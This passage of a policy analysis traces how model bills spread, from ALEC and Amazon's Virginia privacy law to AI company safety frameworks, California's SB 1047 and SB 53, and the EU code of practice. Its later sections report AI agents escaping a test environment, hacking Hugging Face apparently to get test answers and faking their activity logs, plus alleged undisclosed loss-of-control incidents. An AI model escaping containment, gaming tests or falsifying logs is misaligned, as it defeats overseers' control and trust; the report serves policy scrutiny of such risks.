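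Many sponsors knew little about the bills they had copied. Of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed, half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 either did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator, and said he was stunned to hear it. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author.

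In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez tested why some legislators copy model bills more than others. He used leaked ALEC documents to identify which states enacted its bills in 1995 and which legislators sponsored them. Legislators relied on ALEC's drafts when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they were already sympathetic to business. In *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity* (2014), he reports that states that spent less on their legislatures enacted more of the bills. On this account, business gains influence partly by drafting bills that legislatures lack the staff to write, so a state could reduce that influence by hiring more legislative staff.

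### Bills that stop cities from acting

Some model bills exist to prevent local governments from regulating. Cities and counties had raised minimum wages, banned plastic bags and destroyed seized guns, and industry groups that opposed such measures persuaded state legislatures to prohibit them. Kansas barred local rules requiring restaurants to list calories. Arizona and New Hampshire barred local limits on home rentals, which Airbnb had lobbied against. These laws are regulatory ceilings, although the states set no standard of their own.

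Steve Drazkowski, a Minnesota legislator, introduced an ALEC-backed bill against local occupational licences to avoid what he called a "patchwork" of ordinances. That is a reasonable argument for a single statewide rule, but it doesn't justify having no rule.

A model bill can also spread from the states to Congress. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, promoted a "Right to Try" bill giving terminally ill patients access to unapproved drugs. Its chief executive said the institute planned to get the bill passed in enough states to put pressure on Congress. Forty-one states passed it, and a federal version followed in 2018.

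### The case for sharing drafts

People on both sides of American politics defend model bills as normal. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told the reporters that all laws now start this way. The liberal State Innovation Exchange wrote a workplace smoking ban. Other copied bills required sex offenders to register or made voting easier for members of the military. Unions and consumer groups also circulate drafts, and Consumer Reports has written a model state privacy act.

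The Uniform Law Commission, which represents no industry, has been writing model laws since 1892. In 2021 it approved a model privacy act after two years of work with outside advisers and observers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*. But no state's general privacy law follows it. Relationships with legislators may be a reason. Hertel-Fernandez told the 2019 investigation that ALEC provides relationships as well as text, because it approaches legislators when they are first elected and sees them again every year.

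The defenders are right that copying a draft doesn't mean a law is bad, but their argument is weaker on disclosure. A legislator who knows that an insurer helped write a bill can ask what the bill leaves out, and many of the sponsors in the investigation did not know enough to ask.

### Amazon's draft

The Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 came from one company, Amazon, rather than from ALEC, and trade associations then carried its approach to other states. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (2021) drew on hundreds of internal Amazon documents and more than 70 interviews. In 2018, when California was considering the first broad state privacy law, Amazon wrote in a policy update that it preferred no regulation but would try to narrow any that became inevitable. California passed the law anyway. A former employee told Reuters that Amazon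 later put more effort into drafting bills itself and finding friendly legislatures to pass them.

In Virginia, Amazon approached David Marsden, a Democratic state senator who had already sponsored an Amazon-drafted bill on delivery robots. Marsden confirmed that Amazon wrote the privacy bill and that one of its lobbyists gave him the text. He said, "You stick with the horse that's working with you, I guess." Amazon's political donations in Virginia rose from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. According to Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law*, the bill entered the House of Delegates on 20 January 2021, and both chambers had passed it by 5 February. Leonard Bennett, a consumer lawyer, said that consumer advocates were not consulted and learned of the bill only shortly before it passed.

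Amazon worked from an existing bill, though. Virginia's bill was a variant of the Washington Privacy Act, which Senator Reuven Carlyle had introduced in Washington State in 2019 and which borrowed many of its terms from the European Union's data protection law. The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws*, published soon after the vote in Virginia, cited a report that Microsoft had also contributed to the Virginia text, and described the spread of such bills as an attempt to preempt stronger protection.

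Amazon also pointed Marsden to the Future of Privacy Forum, which it described as neutral and had budgeted $100,000 to support in 2018. He referred colleagues' questions to Stacey Gray of the Forum. Gray said that the Forum works independently and has more than 200 donors. The law professor Margot Kaminski told The Register (2022) that it was inaccurate to present Gray's views as those of big technology companies. The Forum has since published some of the most detailed comparisons of state privacy laws, which point out shortcomings in the weaker ones.

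### What Virginia left out

*Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025), published by the Forum, compares California's law with the framework used by Virginia and the states that followed it. The table compares Virginia's original text with California's amended law and two later laws based on the Virginia framework.

| | California | Virginia | Connecticut | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
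| Can individuals sue? | Only over data breaches | No | No | No |
| What counts as selling data | Exchange for money or other benefit | Exchange for money | Exchange for money or other benefit | Exchange for money or other benefit |
| Sensitive data, such as health or religion | People can tell a company to limit its use | Needs consent | Needs consent | Only where strictly necessary for what the customer asked for, and never for sale |
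| Warning before the state can sue | Not guaranteed | Always | Guaranteed only in the early years | Not guaranteed |

California also has a separate privacy agency that can write detailed rules, while Virginia left enforcement to the attorney general alone. California's law covers employees' data as well. Virginia's law is stricter on sensitive data, however, because companies need permission before using it, while in California they can use it unless the resident objects.

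Critics of the Virginia law have focused on its lack of a right for individuals to sue. Amazon opposed such a right, arguing that state officials should handle complaints. But California grants it only for data breaches, so the two states differ less than the criticism implies. Washington State's House of Representatives wanted a stricter version that would let individuals sue to enforce the whole act.

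Virginia's guaranteed warning may matter just as much. The attorney general must give a company time to correct a violation and can sue, for up to $7,500 per violation, only if the company fails to correct it or lies about having done so. The expected penalty for a first violation is therefore close to zero. For example, if a company earns $1 million a year by selling health data without consent and the attorney general finds out after two years, the company can stop selling the data, keep the $2 million and pay no fine.

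### Twenty-two states on one framework

By December 2025, eighteen of the nineteen states with a general privacy law used the Washington framework. Francis puts the population of those eighteen states at about 108 million, compared with 39 million in California. In 2026, Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont brought the number of states with such a law to 23. Morgan Lewis's *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes all four new laws as generally following Virginia's approach, leaving California as the only state with a different model.

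Lobbying explains part of this. The Markup (2022) counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing large technology companies. According to legislators or earlier reporting, companies had supplied draft language in Utah, Virginia, Washington and Minnesota. Politico's *The man quietly rewriting American privacy law* (2024) profiled Andrew Kingman, counsel to the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and General Motors. He had worked to block tougher rules or support business-friendly ones in at least 22 states. In Maine he persuaded a legislator to drop a bill copied from California's law and introduce Connecticut's text instead.

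California's privacy law also kept changing. It began as a ballot initiative, became a bill, changed again through another ballot initiative in 2020, and has grown through regulation since. Francis suggests this instability may have discouraged other states from following its model. Legislators who wanted a text they could copy in one session had few others to choose from. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts later worked from a common pattern on frontier AI in a similar way.

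### Did it block stricter law?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that a weak privacy law that preserves current practice is worse than no law. EPIC and the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, graded 19 state privacy laws and gave eight an F and none an A. If EPIC's argument is right, states that adopted the Virginia framework would not have strengthened it, and states that wanted stronger laws would have settled for it.

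After Delaware amended its privacy law in September 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that more than half of the 23 states had amended theirs. Connecticut is the best example. Senator James Maroney spent three years trying to pass a privacy bill before negotiating one in 2022 that Kingman's coalition would not fight. Consumer Reports supported it to prevent a weaker one. At least seven other states then reused Connecticut's text, and industry lobbyists recommended it. But Connecticut amended its law in 2023, 2025 and 2026, adding protection for health data and a right to challenge certain automated decisions, and extending the law to many smaller companies.

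Most laws based on the framework let a company collect whatever it needs for any purpose it discloses, so it can collect more by listing more purposes in its privacy notice. Maryland's stricter 2024 law ties collection to the product or service the customer requested and bans the sale of sensitive data. Francis notes that parts of the law remain unclear, including whether a company could define selling data as necessary to its service. Moore & Van Allen's *Privacy in Bloom* (2026) reports that even Virginia has tightened its law, moving to ban the sale of precise location data.

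The shared structure seems to have helped stricter provisions spread. Minnesota created a broad right to contest automated decisions, Connecticut adopted a version in 2025, and Vermont copied Connecticut's in 2026. Because the three laws use similar definitions, a legislator can move a clause from one to another with little redrafting. Mintz's *Connecticut Adopts Far-Reaching Amendments* (2026) observes that each revision influences other states, which sometimes follow it.

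Francis thinks one amendment, Connecticut's new limits on data collection, may change little because the limits still depend on what the company discloses. States adopting the framework for the first time can also choose a weak version. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* found that where the Oklahoma and Alabama laws differ from earlier ones, they generally remove obligations. Lobbying had blocked a stronger bill in Oklahoma by 2021, according to The Markup. The strongest and weakest laws based on the framework are therefore growing further apart, as the two American forest standards did.

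The argument that the framework blocks stronger laws holds up on the right to sue. None of the 22 laws on the framework gives individuals a general right to enforce it. In Kentucky, Kingman worked to defeat a senator's bill because it included that right. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue, limits on data collection like Maryland's, and a ban on selling sensitive data. Kingman held weekly calls on messaging with local business groups, and members of three of those groups sent 57 of the 84 emails urging a veto. Governor Phil Scott vetoed the bill, citing local businesses' concerns, and the legislature failed to override him.

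Scott signed a different bill in June 2026. It is stronger than Virginia's law but weaker than the bill Vermont's legislature had passed two years earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* ranks the new law among the broadest in the country, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature added a statement that it will consider a right to sue if the attorney general's office does not get enough money. EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) says EPIC and Consumer Reports urged legislators to vote no in the hope of a stronger law.

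Washington State shows the risk of holding out for a stricter privacy law. Its Senate passed the privacy act by 46 votes to 1 in 2019, but the House did not. In 2020 the two chambers could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue, as Byte Back's *Washington Privacy Act Fails* (2020) records. The bill failed again in 2021 over enforcement. IAPP's *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3*, partly written by industry representatives, judged that year's Senate version more demanding than Virginia's law in several ways. Washington still has no general privacy law, though in 2023 it passed a stricter law for health data that individuals can enforce in court.

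On this evidence, the template raised the minimum level of privacy protection in states that had no privacy law and left them free to add duties, which many did. It also made enforcement by the attorney general alone very hard to remove. Companies had more reason to fight for that limit on enforcement than over any single duty, because it reduces the cost of violating any of them.

States can keep adding duties only while federal law allows it. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans released in April 2026, would override almost all state privacy laws. Members of a House subcommittee split along party lines over the bill at a June hearing (StateScoop, 2026). Amazon had told Reuters that it wanted a national law instead of a patchwork of state ones. If passed, the bill would cancel the duties that Connecticut and Maryland have added since they adopted the framework, and it would stop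 states from adding more.

### Model bills on AI

Companies and trade groups have used the same method for AI. In 2024 Recorded Future News reported that Workday, which sells human resources software, was promoting similar bills on automated hiring in several states. The bills would have made companies assess their tools for discrimination, but only if the tools made a decision or were a "controlling factor" in it, so an employer could argue that its software merely advised a manager. A related California bill, AB 2930, lapsed in August 2024 without a final vote. ALEC has had more success with its model Right to Compute Act, which resembles a law that Montana enacted in April 2025. The Montana law lets government restrict the private use of computing resources only for a compelling reason and by narrow means, which creates a legal obstacle to stricter rules. It also imposes a light planning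 duty by requiring a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls.

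## From company safety frameworks to California's SB 53

The idea behind SB 53 came from a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and companies spent two years adapting it before legislators made it compulsory. No AI company gave California a finished bill, whereas Amazon gave Virginia one. In September 2023 the non-profit, then called ARC Evals and now METR, proposed that leading developers publish "responsible scaling policies". Each policy would state how capable a model the developer could handle with its existing precautions, and when it would stop building or releasing more capable models until the precautions improved.

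METR did not offer these policies as a replacement for regulation. That autumn, Paul Christiano, who then ran the research centre that METR grew out of, argued that voluntary policies would not cover every company, but that trying them out would make good regulation more likely. Critics replied that vague policies would let companies look responsible and reduce the pressure on governments to regulate. Both arguments came up again over SB 53, which passed two years later.

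Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, after consulting METR. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government could penalise a company for breaking these promises. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

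### One framework, from threshold to decision

OpenAI's framework is a useful example because events in 2026 tested it. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

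OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can add slower ones, such as trials with outside experts. An internal advisory group weighs the results, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, so the company has to halt work on it if they are not in place.

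In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied safeguards that its framework also required against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that this requirement covered only models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. It told Fortune (2026) that it was complying with the law.

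The decision rule had more visible effects that August, after a serious security incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the company had paused some internal work. A framework can therefore change what a company does, but the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets ambiguous wording.

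### Promises that companies later loosened

OpenAI's 2025 version dropped persuasion, one of its original risk categories. It also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind likewise noted that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers did the same.

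Anthropic narrowed its policy in May 2025, days before it first applied its stricter security standard, by excluding some sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. In February 2026 it withdrew its original policy's central promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace.

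Also in these revisions, OpenAI began tracking self-improvement, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk. But the promises to stop became weaker overall as models came closer to the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, warned that many of them were quietly walking back commitments, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

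All three companies made some of their promises depend on what competitors did. This is a good argument for a law, because a company that would stop only if its rivals stopped needs someone to bind the rivals. If the voluntary promises were already weakening, judging a law against company practice in 2025 would also overstate what companies would have done without it.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

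California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both chambers passed it that August. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully, and write a detailed safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. The bill would have required reasonable care to prevent such harm and banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year.

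The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties for negligence before any harm occurred. Legislators removed that power in August 2024, after Anthropic had criticised it, and also dropped a proposed new regulator.

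| Company | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed. It said the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate frontier AI |
| Google | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed. It said the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, without formally endorsing it |
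| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, said California should probably pass it |

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical" in a letter to the governor, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

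Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to advise on a different approach. Their June 2025 report endorsed no bill but recommended a principle of "trust, but verify". State Senator Wiener's office said in a press release that SB 53 drew on the group's recommendations.

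SB 1047 is an unusually solid example of a stricter alternative because the legislature passed it and only the governor's veto stopped it.

### SB 53, clause by clause

Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it became law. OpenAI had opposed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). So although the template came from company practice, companies did not control the drafting as closely as Amazon did in Virginia.

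The act has two tiers. Every frontier developer, including one that has only begun to train its first model above the computing threshold, must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue also need a safety framework, so a start-up with $400 million does not need one even if its model is equally powerful. The act does not cover models trained with computing power below the threshold, even if they have the same abilities.

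A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including safeguards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the act sets no thresholds of its own. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The developer must review its framework every year and may change it, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

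Once a large developer publishes its framework, it can be fined for breaking its own commitments, as Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company runs a legal risk if it describes precautions it does not take.

Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

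- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

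The act protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The gap is smaller than that title suggests, because Kodama and Chen point out that California already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its framework, but has less protection when reporting a danger that the framework allows.

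Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have a framework, so one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this fine. The act's bar on local rules applies to ordinances adopted in 2025 or later. Hardly any local government was planning such an ordinance, so the bar has probably blocked little so far.

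The table compares these duties with what companies were already doing and with the vetoed bill.

| | Company practice before SB 53 | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published by about a dozen companies | Large developers must publish one | Developers of covered models must write one and publish a redacted copy |
| Following it | Voluntary | Required | Required, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
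| Releasing a dangerous model | Some promised not to, by their own thresholds | No ban | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Outside checks | Some invited evaluators | Must disclose how it uses them | Yearly independent audit |
| Ability to shut a model down | Up to the company | Not required | Required |
| Reporting incidents | Up to the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
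| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |

Companies had already converged on publishing a safety framework and saying who tests their models, and SB 53 makes both legal duties. It adds two things the companies had not given themselves, a legal duty to follow the framework and a place to report incidents. It omits METR's original condition that a developer stop when its safeguards are inadequate, although the Seoul signatories had promised to do so.

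### Two documents and a very low threshold

In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the act and kept its scaling policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI also separates its compliance document from its Preparedness Framework. Companies have good reasons to do this, since a legal document needs stable, precise wording, while a research organisation may want to state ambitions it isn't sure it can meet. But the act requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the act. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general can use it only indirectly, for instance by showing that the company misled people about how it manages risk.

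Like the meat plants, a company can avoid both the cost of a safeguard and the penalty for omitting it by leaving it out of its plan. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safeguard costs an AI company $5 million a year and the state has a one in ten chance of detecting its absence. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000 per violation, so keeping the promise would be cheaper than breaking it only if the company expected more than 50 separate violations a year. But reputation and staff pressure give companies reasons to make such promises and keep them, and probably matter more to them than the fines do.

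The framework xAI published in August 2025 shows how little a company could lawfully promise. To guard against loss of control, xAI used a benchmark that measures how often a model lies under pressure, and it would release a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. Critics found this threshold absurdly lenient, and a model could pass it while being dangerous in ways the benchmark does not measure. SB 53 would require xAI to publish the threshold and keep to it, but not to choose a better one. The USDA at least had its own Salmonella limit until the court removed the penalty for exceeding it, while California has no equivalent limit for AI models.

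### The incident that did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

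Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, which ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm. The fourth requires deception outside a test designed to provoke it and a material increase in catastrophic risk. On the facts known in July, they thought each element was uncertain and the increase in risk was the hardest to meet. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that deception occurred but does little to settle whether catastrophic risk increased.

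A reporting rule is supposed to reveal dangers before officials know how serious they are, but SB 53's rule requires the company to judge the seriousness first. The required summaries of internal risk assessments could fill some of the gap, but a company must summarise only the assessments it makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules give companies an incentive to assess less, unless the law also sets a minimum for the assessments. They recommend giving an agency power to refine the reporting rules. SB 53 gives California no such general power, whereas the state's privacy agency can keep extending the privacy law.

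Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting. The bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and failures of the controls around it, even if no one was injured. But the incident would still have had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, since its release ban did not apply to tests. Auditors might have found the weak test environment, or they might only have confirmed that OpenAI had followed its protocol.

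Mandatory audits would also have given companies less control over what outsiders examine. OpenAI let the METR and Redwood investigators study 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to assess compliance every year, even if the company objected.

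The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was never meant to force companies to report every security breach. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but it is a poor defence when a developer's own models escape a test and attack another company, which is close to the danger the act was written to address.

### What enforcement has happened

California had not announced a fine under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the act took effect. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI, saying the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest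 model releases*). The group could make these complaints only because companies must publish their promises, which is a gain over unpublished plans like those under the Massachusetts chemicals law.

The state did act against OpenAI by another route, serving a subpoena in late September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI.

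The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI, and the suit does not rest on SB 53. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is the kind of conduct SB 53 penalises, but the complaint uses this to argue that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were misleading. The Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices in general, so the state could in principle rely on a breach of SB 53 in the same case.

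The older laws carry smaller fines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. It also reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed 27. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. A court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled.

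The main advantage of the older laws is that a judge can order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only fines. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

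Investigators therefore learned of the 80 incidents by questioning the company rather than through the reporting channel that SB 53 created. That reflects poorly on the act, but it also shows that the act did not displace the older laws. A statute that treated compliance with a company's own framework as a defence to other claims would have done much more damage here.

### A first floor or the status quo in law

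Supporters describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, calls the law a critical first step. In its account, the law relies on companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives officials the means to check them. The report also argues that California needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office. These moves don't make the argument wrong, but they show that a small group of people both writes about these laws and works under them.

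Others argue that California wrote into law what companies were already doing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that a breach would be especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the low floor to technology industry lobbying that weakened the bill before it passed.

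Johnston's complaints are some evidence against the strongest version of this view. Before 2026, a watchdog that caught a company breaking its framework could only embarrass it, whereas now it can ask the attorney general to act. The law also covers companies that would have preferred to publish nothing, and a company that weakens its framework must publicly explain why. The law raised the minimum standard above earlier practice, though by less for a company like xAI than a count of published frameworks would suggest.

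SB 53 falls well short of SB 1047 on audits, the power to stop a release, and incidents like the one in July. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports the usual defence that only a modest law could have passed in 2024. That defence is weaker for 2025, when the realistic question was whether he would have vetoed SB 53 over yearly audits alone. An earlier version of the bill required those audits only to check that companies followed their own protocols, and delayed them to let an auditing industry develop. This demanded far less than SB 1047, and nobody tested whether Newsom would have accepted it.

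Whether SB 53 also held back stricter law depends on what California does next. Newsom's office says the act was designed to be updated as threats change, and from 2027 a state department must recommend changes to its definitions every year. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the act. The request may reflect self-interest as well as alarm, since a company that has already had to disclose a great deal loses little if its competitors must do the same. Either way, it removes one of the objections that kept the 2025 bill modest.

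## The European code of practice for general AI models

California lets each company choose its own safety thresholds and can fine it for ignoring them. The European Union wrote the duties first, then asked outside experts to work out how companies could meet them. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to providers, the companies that place AI models on the EU market. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any general model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

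The Act does not explain in detail how to meet these obligations. A voluntary code of practice does, and providers can rely on it to show that they comply. But following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the European Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law.

National governments have little room to make up for a weak code. The Act aims to set the same rules across the EU, and only the Commission can enforce its provisions on general models.

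### Who wrote it

The Commission's AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024. According to *AI Act*, a French news report by ActuIA, thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from over 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. Nine of the thirteen wrote the chapter on safety and security, which matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, as well as vice-chairs Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *From Principles to Rules*, and Marta Ziosi, lead author of the Carnegie report on SB 53. Participants commented on three drafts, and the chairs held separate workshops for model providers.

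The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its main aims as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text and adding essential details. The final version, published in July 2025, simplified the text further, cutting the safety commitments from sixteen to ten. Much of this was merging, but some duties became less prominent. Outside assessment and protection for staff who raise concerns each had their own commitment in the third draft. Outside assessment is now in an appendix, and staff protection is one example of a healthy risk culture. Large-scale discrimination, which the first draft listed among the main systemic risks, is now something companies consider when they compile their own list.

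### From a company threshold to a risk tier

Company frameworks rely on capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned this practice into a general duty to set "systemic risk tiers". For each main risk, a signatory has to:

- define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do
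- include at least one tier that the model has not reached
- describe the safeguards that each tier calls for
- estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
- justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in testing

Some companies would have to change their frameworks to meet these conditions. "Critical" was the top level in OpenAI's 2025 framework, and its Astra model reached that level in cybersecurity in August 2026, so the code would require OpenAI to define a further tier. xAI's test for loss of control measured how often a model lies under pressure, which is a tendency rather than a capability. Under the code, a tier may take account of tendencies but cannot rest on them alone.

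The company still decides where each tier lies, but it must defend the choice to the AI Office. The code also requires its framework to be at least "state of the art", which the drafters defined as going beyond "best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers currently accept as best, so the AI Office has an argument against a company that merely matches its competitors. However, many of the duties require only "appropriate" measures, which best practice can satisfy, so the standard for much of the code is still what the companies agree is best.

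The code also restores the condition that California left out, under which a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withdraw it where necessary. The code makes no general exception for companies whose competitors are less careful, but its security duties do not apply to models weaker than one that anyone can download.

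### What the code adds to company practice

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a category of risk, persuasion, that it had dropped from its own framework three months before the code came out.

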